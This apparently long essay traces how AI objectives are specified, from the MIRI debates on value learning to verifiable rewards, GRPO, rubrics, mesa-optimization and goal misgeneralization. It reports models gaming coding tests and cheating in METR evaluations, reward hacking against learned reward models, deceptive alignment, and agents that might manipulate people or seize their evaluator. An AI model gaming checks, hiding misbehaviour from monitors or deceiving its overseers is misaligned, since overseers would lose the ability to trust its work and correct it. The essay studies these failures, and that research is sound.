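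The argument resumed in 2024, after Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay. He granted that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but insisted that nobody knew how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal. He also argued that the evaluator has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that it can get the same result by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the evaluator, partly because he thought judging work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues had assumed the same in 2018, but later experiments on human judges only partly support it.

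### What the earlier texts say

In a note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says it misrepresents the essay to cite it as proof that MIRI expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He correctly points out that the device in the story isn't an AI, and that the essay is about how much information human values contain. But the user in the story has to specify what he wants, and fails to, so the essay is also fair evidence that Yudkowsky thought specification was hard.

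Both sides can cite Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, from 2008. He wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data could fully settle. This matches Barnett's account of where MIRI thought the difficulty lay. But Yudkowsky added that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases themselves and would need full moral arguments to decide them. An AI that gives ordinary answers to familiar questions wouldn't meet that standard.

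Barnett's best evidence comes from Arbital. Its page on the complexity of value says that building a nice AI is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Another page, which Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky, describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. The page says that having this function "probably solves the whole problem", which is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's claim that MIRI never considered such a function important. However, this function is much better than GPT-4, which gives ordinary opinions about situations described in words.

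Barnett responded to this gap by citing a third Arbital page, on AIs built for limited tasks. These AIs would need only enough of human values to do things like cure cancer without killing the patients. The page called even this "still difficult", and GPT-4's ability to work out what people mean does look like progress on it.

The two talks also support Barnett's reading, though less completely than he suggests. In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a story about programmers who give a machine the wrong utility function to explain why alignment is hard. Bensinger pointed out that the machine's utility function is wrong, not its beliefs. This answers anyone who thinks the story is about a machine that misunderstands people, but Barnett was also talking about a wrong utility function.

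In 2017 Soares used as an example the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said the critical work lay mostly in designing a good way to learn values and in connecting the resulting objective correctly to the part of the system that optimizes it. He named both difficulties, but listeners could hardly have guessed from this that one of them was 80% of the problem.

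Soares explained in 2023 that he had often started with the fragility of values because most audiences needed to hear about it first. Bensinger said that, looking back, MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of getting a system to adopt the intended goal.

MIRI's writers have strong evidence of their own. In the abstract of his paper on value learning, Soares warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as intended. He and Fallenstein had made the same point in 2014 with their example of contraceptives. Bensinger's older essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* describes a superintelligence that understands human values perfectly but keeps the crude utility function its programmers gave it, which fails to capture what they meant.

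Barnett was right that MIRI had presented specifying values as both hard and important, and his opponents were right that they had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. GPT-4 is good evidence that people can convey what they want in limited tasks more easily than MIRI's writers had suggested, but much weaker evidence about how easily they could specify a goal for a machine that optimizes without limit.

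One reason for the surprise may be that Yudkowsky expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became superintelligent. In 2010 he praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett suggested that on this view, language ability would have come too late to help with alignment. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4, but he did not concede that it undermined his main argument.

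### Why pursuing values might be harder than learning them

A reader of Yudkowsky's comment asked why preferences should be harder to instill than knowledge. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. Poor reasoning that causes mistakes in biology will probably cause them in economics too, so training on many subjects corrects it. Caring less about people doesn't make a system worse at either subject.

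Another commenter objected that training can penalize anything its designers choose. If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, a system will lose points for behaving badly just as it would for getting facts wrong. Bensinger replied that a system with some other goal could earn those points too, if it believed that behaving well served its goal. His reply raises a serious problem for any test based only on behaviour, but the problem applies only if the system already has another goal and can plan around its training. The possibility of such a system doesn't show how often training produces one.

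Another comment in the thread gave a more precise reason why knowledge might not help. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to describe in terms of what the system already knows, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. At first, human values take 100 bits to describe and some unwanted goal takes 90. After the system has learned more about the world, they take 20 and 10. Human values are now much easier to describe, but the unwanted goal is still 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. Under these assumptions, learning about people makes their values a more likely goal relative to the alternatives only if it shortens the description of those values by more than it shortens the others, and GPT-4's good answers don't show whether it does.

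Other commenters doubted that "knowing" and "caring" are as separate in a language model as MIRI's writers assumed, since GPT-4 gives helpful answers by predicting them. One asked what evidence about the model's inner workings could justify saying that it only predicts preferences and has none of its own. A sceptic replied that a model's first word often settles whether it will refuse a dangerous request, which leaves little room for anything like human deliberation. Neither argument is conclusive, since a quick decision can still reflect a preference, and several kinds of mechanism can produce helpful behaviour.

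### What would change their minds

Barnett wanted his opponents to name a kind of moral judgment that people could make but AI models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares instead proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, or on text with everything influenced by the alignment community removed, and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with something like *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only loosely and that most people would presumably fail it too.

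Soares also recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If so, he expected GPT-4's good answers, and they gave him little reason to change his mind.

Bensinger asked for a specific way to use language ability to make a superintelligence safer. One commenter suggested making AI systems think in text that people can read. Bensinger said MIRI had been interested in similar work, but he didn't think it solved a major part of the problem. A comment on MIRI's side said the central role of language models was a small reason for optimism on these grounds, while the opacity of deep learning was a huge reason for pessimism. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agreed with MIRI, thought current models care about people's preferences, but not robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate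 filters, stop users from persuading models to ignore their safeguards.

The philosopher William MacAskill later wrote a critical review of MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger replied, and MacAskill responded. They disagreed about how useful human evolution is as a guide to AI training, which bears on whether a system will pursue the goals its developers intend. Max Harms, commenting on the exchange, agreed with MacAskill that the analogy is informative but of limited value, though he disagreed with MacAskill's overall conclusion. In his view, the most basic difference is that developers are trying to achieve something and evolution wasn't. Developers can also test a model and retrain it, but this helps only if their tests reveal what the model is pursuing.

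## Verifiable rewards: hand-written objectives return in reasoning models

By 2023, developers usually finished training a language model with a reward model learned from judgments of its answers, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. They returned to hand-written objectives for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. For much of these models' training, a program written by people checks each answer and assigns the reward.

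In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the method its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Their model earned a reward only when a program confirmed that its answer was correct. They added this as a last stage, after the model had learned from example answers and from comparisons between answers. In the largest version, this stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9% to 67.3%, while the score on one programming test fell from 97.2% to 95.9%.

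### Points for the right answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more heavily on programmed rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that later appeared in *Nature*, describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by training a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples.

R1-Zero was trained with two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. For the format reward, a program checked that the model had put its working between the right labels. Neither reward measured the quality of the working, so a correct answer scored the same whether the reasoning was sound or flawed. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training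 because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek combined several attempts at each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%, far above the average competitor's. The model's working also grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded either habit separately. Pretraining also contributed, because the web text contained a lot of mathematics and code. The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then favoured the good ones.

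DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same weakness in Atari games in 2018. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a more recent case at OpenAI, in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used those models' answers to train new ones. Several models ended up mentioning creatures repeatedly.

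DeepSeek returned to hand-written rewards because models exploited learned ones. This nearly reverses the argument of 2016 and 2017, when researchers turned to learned rewards partly because agents were exploiting hand-written ones. Both arguments seem right for the cases they were based on. A game's score is a poor guide to whether a boat is racing well, but when a problem has one numerical answer, checking the model's answer against it leaves little to exploit.

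### Eight answers to one question

DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and gave the policy credit for doing better than the estimate. The newer method saves the cost of that network. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

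Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the mean and standard deviation are over the whole group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the effect.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The accuracy rewards alone have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

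| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer has the largest effect on training when the model rarely gets the question right, and a question it always or never gets right has no effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that engineers often generate many answers to each prompt because an answer's advantage is calculated only by comparison with the others. DeepSeek generated 16 for each question.

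The same arithmetic applies when a check is faulty. Suppose a coding task includes a test that expects the wrong output, so no correct program can pass. If all eight of the model's attempts are honest, they all fail and the faulty test does no harm. But if one attempt passes the test with a trick, its advantage is +2.65, more than either correct answer received in the first example. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly when the model has only just found it.

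This method was still in use in 2026. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards of 1 or 0 from a program. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so too, with a rule-based checker, but leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Ziegler and colleagues had used such a penalty to keep their model close to human text. DeepSeek kept the penalty but gave it a weight of only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Over a long run, the model's text could therefore become very different from what it produced at the start. That would be risky with a reward model that goes wrong on unfamiliar text, but a program that compares two numbers is just as reliable when the model's reasoning looks strange.

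### What the first rewards left out

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The programmed rewards didn't depend on readability, much as the cleaning robot's objective didn't depend on the vase.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added another hand-written reward, equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before its first round of reinforcement learning, and on about 800,000 more examples after it. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

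DeepSeek's final round of reinforcement learning used programmed rewards for reasoning problems and learned reward models for everything else. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek language model, following written instructions, had judged which answer in each pair was better, so these "human preferences" came from people only indirectly.

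| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final round | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (user preference) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

With programmed rewards alone, the model came close to its final mathematics score but was much worse at ordinary requests. The final round of training hardly changed the mathematics score and greatly improved the preference scores. That round combined several kinds of reward, so the learned reward models may not account for all of the improvement.

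DeepSeek used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. It considered reward hacking unsolved for tasks such as writing, where nobody knows how to program a reliable check and a model that optimizes for long enough may find shortcuts in a learned reward.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Programs are harder to check than numbers. A set of tests covers only part of what a program might do, so code can pass without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that handled particular test cases specially instead of solving the general problem. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributed some of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which had rewarded it.

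Their own comparison suggests the effect is broader. R1 gamed its tasks 56% more often than the DeepSeek model it came from. Across the four models they compared before and after reasoning training, the rate rose by an average of 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings. All four had been trained with programmed rewards on mathematics and code, which may explain the larger increase in coding. Some had also been trained with reward models, so the programmed checks may not be the only cause.

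In one of their coding settings, they included a test that expected a wrong output, and they told the model it could stop and submit nothing. A model gamed the task if it submitted code that passed every test, including the wrong one. The easy version of this setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming.

Rewarding such tricks may also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite several experiments in which reinforcing certain hacks led to more harmful behaviour, including one that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. If this holds for widely used models, a mistake in a check on code could worsen a model's behaviour outside programming too.

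Outside researchers rarely see a company's training, so they look for cheating in finished models. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, and treats its cheating there as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. Telling o3 not to cheat had made almost no difference on one task, and the model also cheated in 14 of 20 runs of that task when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

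A year later, the problem had become serious enough to interfere with measuring what a model could do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

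| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

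METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more worrying tendencies. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Its 2025 post had warned that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggested correcting the faulty check instead. Soares considered this kind of patch inadequate for a superintelligence, though it is a sensible way to maintain a set of programming tests.

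### How often are the tests wrong?

Two audits by OpenAI give some idea of how hard it is to write good tests for code. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. Experienced engineers had already checked the problems for faults, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined the 138 that o3 hadn't solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

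The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation, which affected 35.5% of the audited problems. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%.

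OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that between 15% and 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

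Other faults in SWE-Bench Pro let incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

Both audits examined benchmarks, which measure finished models, so they can't show how often the checks in a company's training are wrong. But some training material is similar to the benchmarks. R1's included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, with tests to check each fix. If experts working on a public benchmark leave this many errors, developers who need many thousands of training tasks have reason to expect some as well. An overly strict test could teach a model to guess what the test's author had in mind, and a test that checks too little would reward it for stopping before the work is done.

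### Principles in prose

Many requests have no correct answer for a program to look up. For these, developers can still describe what they want in ordinary language and have a language model judge whether a response fits the description.

For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers wrote a short list of principles, which a model used to criticize and revise its own answers. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and the researchers trained a reward model on those judgments. People provided no labels for harmful answers. Developers can change the objective by editing the list, whereas changing a reward model trained on human ratings requires new ratings. The list also makes the principles easier for outsiders to inspect.

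Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much longer documents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, gives reasons for its guidance and leaves a lot to the model's judgment, but it also sets a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on whose instructions take priority. A developer's instructions normally override a user's, and neither can override OpenAI's most basic rules.

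A rubric applies the same idea to a single request. It lists several criteria with weights, and a judge decides which ones an answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼ × cⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. If a user describes chest pain, the rubric might give 0.6 for advising urgent medical care, 0.3 for asking about medication and 0.1 for plain language. A plainly worded answer that advises urgent care but doesn't ask about medication would score 0.7.

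Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, which a program can check. Developers can therefore combine verifiable rewards with other rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which programmed rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize bad mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use feedback from subject experts to extend the approach to tasks that a program can't check.

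These methods ease one of the oldest difficulties with hand-written objectives. Bostrom's programmer had to define happiness in terms of mathematical operators and memory registers. Someone writing a rubric can use the word "happy", because the judge has learned from human text how people use it. But the writer still has to think of everything that matters. If the chest-pain rubric never mentions dangerous drug combinations, an answer that recommends one can still get full marks.

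The judge's interpretation also becomes part of the objective, so two judges can turn the same sentence into different rewards. DeepSeek's warning about learned rewards probably applies too, since a model under training can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. Checking an answer against a list may be easier than writing a good answer, but that doesn't make the judge reliable enough for unlimited training.

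### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the prominent reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton looked beyond exam questions and argued that future AI agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. If people rate an agent's answers without seeing the results of following them, the agent can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton preferred rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results.

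They proposed that a neural network combine the measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal, instead of a programmer fixing one measure forever. The user's feedback would adjust that reward over time. The objective would be partly learned, because people's satisfaction would be used to choose which facts about the world to reward.

The measurements would still be proxies. A health assistant rewarded for more sleep and a lower resting heart rate might score well by recommending sedatives. Silver and Sutton thought people could correct a bad reward as they went along. If an agent were making too many paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

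The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Silver and Sutton's proposal left the technical alignment problem unsolved. A capable agent that seeks approval or good measurements may get them by deceiving or manipulating people, and it has a reason to hide whatever would make people change its reward. Silver and Sutton's plan for correction looks reasonable for a health app that people can inspect and switch off. Byrnes worried about agents that can anticipate the correction, the case Yudkowsky described in 2001.

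### How much of the older idea returned

Hand-written objectives have returned in the sense that people are again writing explicit criteria in code, and models are again exploiting them. But these criteria cover much less than the utility functions in early writing on superintelligence, which ranked whole futures and so had to account for everything people value. DeepSeek's mathematics check only had to recognize the right number, and DeepSeek used other rewards when it wanted a model that was also helpful and safe.

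Another difference is that R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas the imagined maximizer had no source of values except its formula. The accuracy reward made some of the things this model could already write more likely than others. It didn't have to specify what a mathematical argument looks like, let alone what people want.

"Revival" therefore describes the method fairly, but it is misleading when applied to the older plan of putting human values into a formula. Using narrow checks also gives only partial protection. A coding test doesn't measure honesty, but training on it can still make a model less honest if cheating passes the test.

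## What the proposals share: learn the objective, then maximize it

DeepSeek's answer checker and the reward model of 2017 each give a score, and a separate process looks for behaviour that scores well. In nearly all the proposals since 2001, a system or its designers first obtain an objective as a separate object, and then something optimizes it. This learn-then-maximize picture works equally well with a formula somebody wrote, a reward inferred from behaviour or a network trained on ratings, because the maximizing part stays the same.

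### A box that learns and a box that maximizes

Soares drew the picture for an audience at Google in 2017. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of that talk, he begins with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, whose program amounts to one line:

choose an action a with a high value of E[U | a]

Here U is the objective, worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and E[U | a] is the expected score after the broom takes action a. "Argmax" means the option with the highest score. Soares called the broom's version "sorta-argmax" because a real machine has no time to examine every option. His diagram adds a value-learning process that supplies U, and the rest of the broom's program can stay the same.

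In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* claimed a practical benefit for the same division: "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for." For example, if a cleaning robot's reward model gives low scores to broken vases, its owner could conclude that the robot is trying to avoid breaking vases, without studying how it moves. But this only works if the robot optimizes the reward model, and Leike and colleagues acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that training might not produce such a robot.

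By 2019 people were describing this as the field's traditional plan. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, Garriga Alonso (2019) summed it up as an attempt to learn "(or write down)" all of human values and then give them to an AI to maximize. In this summary, learning values and writing them down are two ways to get the objective that the AI maximizes.

### Five assumptions

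The idea of learning an objective and then maximizing it usually involves five assumptions: the objective is a separate object, people already have fixed preferences, a single number captures those preferences, one person can represent everyone, and the trained system will pursue the objective it was trained on.

In the table, "stated" means a proposal states the assumption openly or builds it into its formulas. "Questioned" means the proposal raises a doubt about the assumption, and "passed over" means it relies on the assumption without discussing it.

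| Proposal | Separate object | Fixed preferences | Single number | One person for all | System pursues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, 2000 | Stated | Passed over | Stated | Passed over | Doesn't arise: the method only infers a reward |
| Hibbard, 2001 | Stated | Passed over; he conceded the problem in 2012 | Questioned | Not assumed | Passed over |
| Dewey, 2011 | Stated | Passed over | Stated | Passed over | True by definition |
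| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | True by definition |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Stated | Stated, as a simplification | Stated | Set aside openly | Questioned |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Stated | Passed over | Stated | Passed over | Passed over |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Stated | Passed over; Wei Dai questioned it | Stated | Set aside openly | Questioned |

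The researchers acknowledged some of these assumptions. Leike and colleagues wrote that they were considering one agent and one user, and they named the reward-result gap as a problem. Soares introduced his diagram as "dramatically simplified". He also put off the question of which people should control an AI because, he argued, even well-meaning people didn't yet know how to get good results from one.

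Soares also questioned whether a trained system would pursue its training objective. He returned to the comparison with natural selection, which favoured only genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things. He expected that a network trained as a black box would, by default, develop a goal that matched its designers' objective in training but diverged from it in some new situations. He thought the most important part of alignment was being able to look inside a system and check.

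The designs in the table agree most on treating the objective as a separate object. Armstrong had shown in 2015 that an agent can interfere with the process that teaches it its values, so learning the objective and maximizing it may not stay separate. But his remedies kept the utility function and changed how the agent handled updates to it. Leike and colleagues presented separation as a choice. They thought it would make a system easier to trust, and contrasted clean designs with "training a big blob of parameters end-to-end". A language model that learns both its knowledge and its habits from human text is closer to the second kind of system.

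### Does a capable machine have to maximize something?

Besides these five assumptions, the picture assumes that the finished system maximizes its learned objective. Taylor and colleagues suggested weakening this assumption in 2016 with mild optimization. In a series of posts on value learning in 2018 and 2019, alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the reason for believing it.

The usual reason for assuming a maximizer was an argument from coherence. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with tea, after three swaps it has tea again and is three pennies poorer. Only preferences that fit a utility function are safe from such exploitation. Since nobody could exploit a superintelligence, the argument goes, it must act like an expected-utility maximizer. If that were right, designers could influence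 only the utility function.

Shah replied that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could assign 1 to whatever it does and 0 to anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann had used almost the same argument to show that the assumption that a person "likes whatever she does" fits any record of her behaviour. So the claim that a superintelligence will maximize expected utility doesn't by itself distinguish a machine that takes over the world from one that only twitches.

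Shah still accepted the old worries for any AI whose internal reasoning maximizes a simple function, and he thought people might well build goal-directed systems because they are useful. But people would be choosing to build them, and could choose otherwise. He suggested looking at systems that follow human norms while doing a task, or that interpret instructions with common sense.

AI Impacts answered that systems still face pressure to become coherent. A system that notices its preferences are losing it money has a reason to fix them, and developers will tend to keep the systems that waste less. This argument is convincing about the direction of the pressure, but its strength depends on how much a system loses by being incoherent, which for many systems may be very little. The alternatives to maximizers also have drawbacks. A maximizer is efficient by design and has a well-developed theory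 behind it, while nobody has an equally precise account of what it means to follow instructions with common sense.

### What a single number leaves out

Economists define a preference by what a person chooses, which lets them ignore the reasons for the choice. Sotala argued that a machine meant to act on people's values must take those reasons into account. His best example is American land law, which traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above, up to an indefinite height. Under that rule, aeroplanes trespassed on every property they flew over. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that had recorded only the old preference for ownership without an upper limit would have grounded the planes. To reach the court's answer, it would have needed information about why landowners cared about the air above their land and how little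 flights high overhead affected those reasons.

Sotala listed other cases a utility function handles badly, such as an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. He pointed to evidence that the brain processes wanting and liking separately, so people can want something they don't enjoy. He published this in 2016 while working at MIRI, so doubts about preferences were circulating inside the small group that had done most to promote value learning.

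In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the broadest case against the dominant approach, which they call "preferentist". It assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and that alignment means matching AI systems to human preferences. They reject all three claims, partly because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

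A standard argument in philosophy is that a utility function can't represent some preferences. Suppose a woman can become a musician or a lawyer and doesn't prefer either career. Suppose someone then offers her an extra $1,000 to become a lawyer. She still can't decide, and this doesn't look irrational. No assignment of numbers gives this result, because if U(law) = U(music), then U(law + $1,000) must be greater than U(music). A reward model trained on her choices would represent her hesitation as a near tie, so small differences in score would decide between the careers.

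Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, rather than preferences, and that the people it affects would negotiate those standards. A pharmacist, for instance, can behave well by following rules that doctors, patients and regulators can all accept, without discovering everything a customer values. The long documents that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish about how their models should behave look like a partial step in this direction, although the companies write them. Somebody would still have to train the AI by turning "a good assistant would do this" into a signal, in practice often a number, that changes a network.

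Combining many people's values adds another difficulty. Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI, drew on impossibility theorems from ethics in a paper subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function". The theorems appear to show that no formal definition of what is good for a population can avoid violating strong moral intuitions. Here is a simple case with invented numbers:

| Population | Wellbeing of each person | Total | Average |
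|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 80 | 800 | 80 |
| 1,000 people | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

A machine that maximizes total happiness would choose a thousand people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier population if the thousand had the higher total. A machine that maximizes average happiness avoids this, but it can raise the average by letting the least happy people die, as Hibbard noticed in 2001. Impossibility theorems in population ethics show that more sophisticated formulas have other problems. These theorems matter most for a machine that decides how many people exist. For a more limited system, such as a cleaning robot, the more pressing question is whose judgments train it.

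Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick took up that question in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). They traced how the method combines ideas from fields that had used "cost", "reward" and "preference" to mean different things. An economist's preference ranks options for one person, while a control engineer's cost is a quantity that the engineer chooses. A reward model turns preferences into something like an engineer's cost, usually by pooling answers from many raters. Lambert and colleagues complained that developers published too little about their reward models for outsiders to judge how well this works, though they didn't claim that it can't.

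*Utility Engineering* presents evidence that a utility function fits the choices of capable language models. That evidence doesn't show that one fits people's choices, and London and Mohseni point out that people may refine their values as they go.

### Trained on one objective, pursuing another

The assumption that a system will pursue its training objective has attracted the most technical work. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what training optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. It reserves the word "optimizer" for something that searches through options and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer in this sense, because it keeps water in a bottle only as a result of a person's design and does no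 searching itself.

A neural network could become an optimizer in this sense if searching helped it do well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta". Its objective is the mesa-objective, and the one used in training is the base objective. They call the task of making these two agree "inner alignment", and the task of making the base objective agree with what the programmers want "outer alignment". Most of the earlier proposals were about outer alignment.

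In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might go to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, "deceptive alignment", in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it during training only because this serves some other goal.

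"Risks from Learned Optimization" says that it was very poorly understood when training produces mesa-optimizers, and that it might be possible to prevent them altogether. It also says that it was unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe behaviour it warns about. Its account still keeps much of the old picture, since a mesa-optimizer has an explicit objective and a process that maximizes it, but both are now inside the network and nobody chose the objective.

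### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with a simple video game, CoinRun, showed a failure of this general kind. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want. The character starts at the far left, obstacles kill it on contact, and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right.

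In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had kept their skill but seemed to be using it to move right rather than to get the coin.

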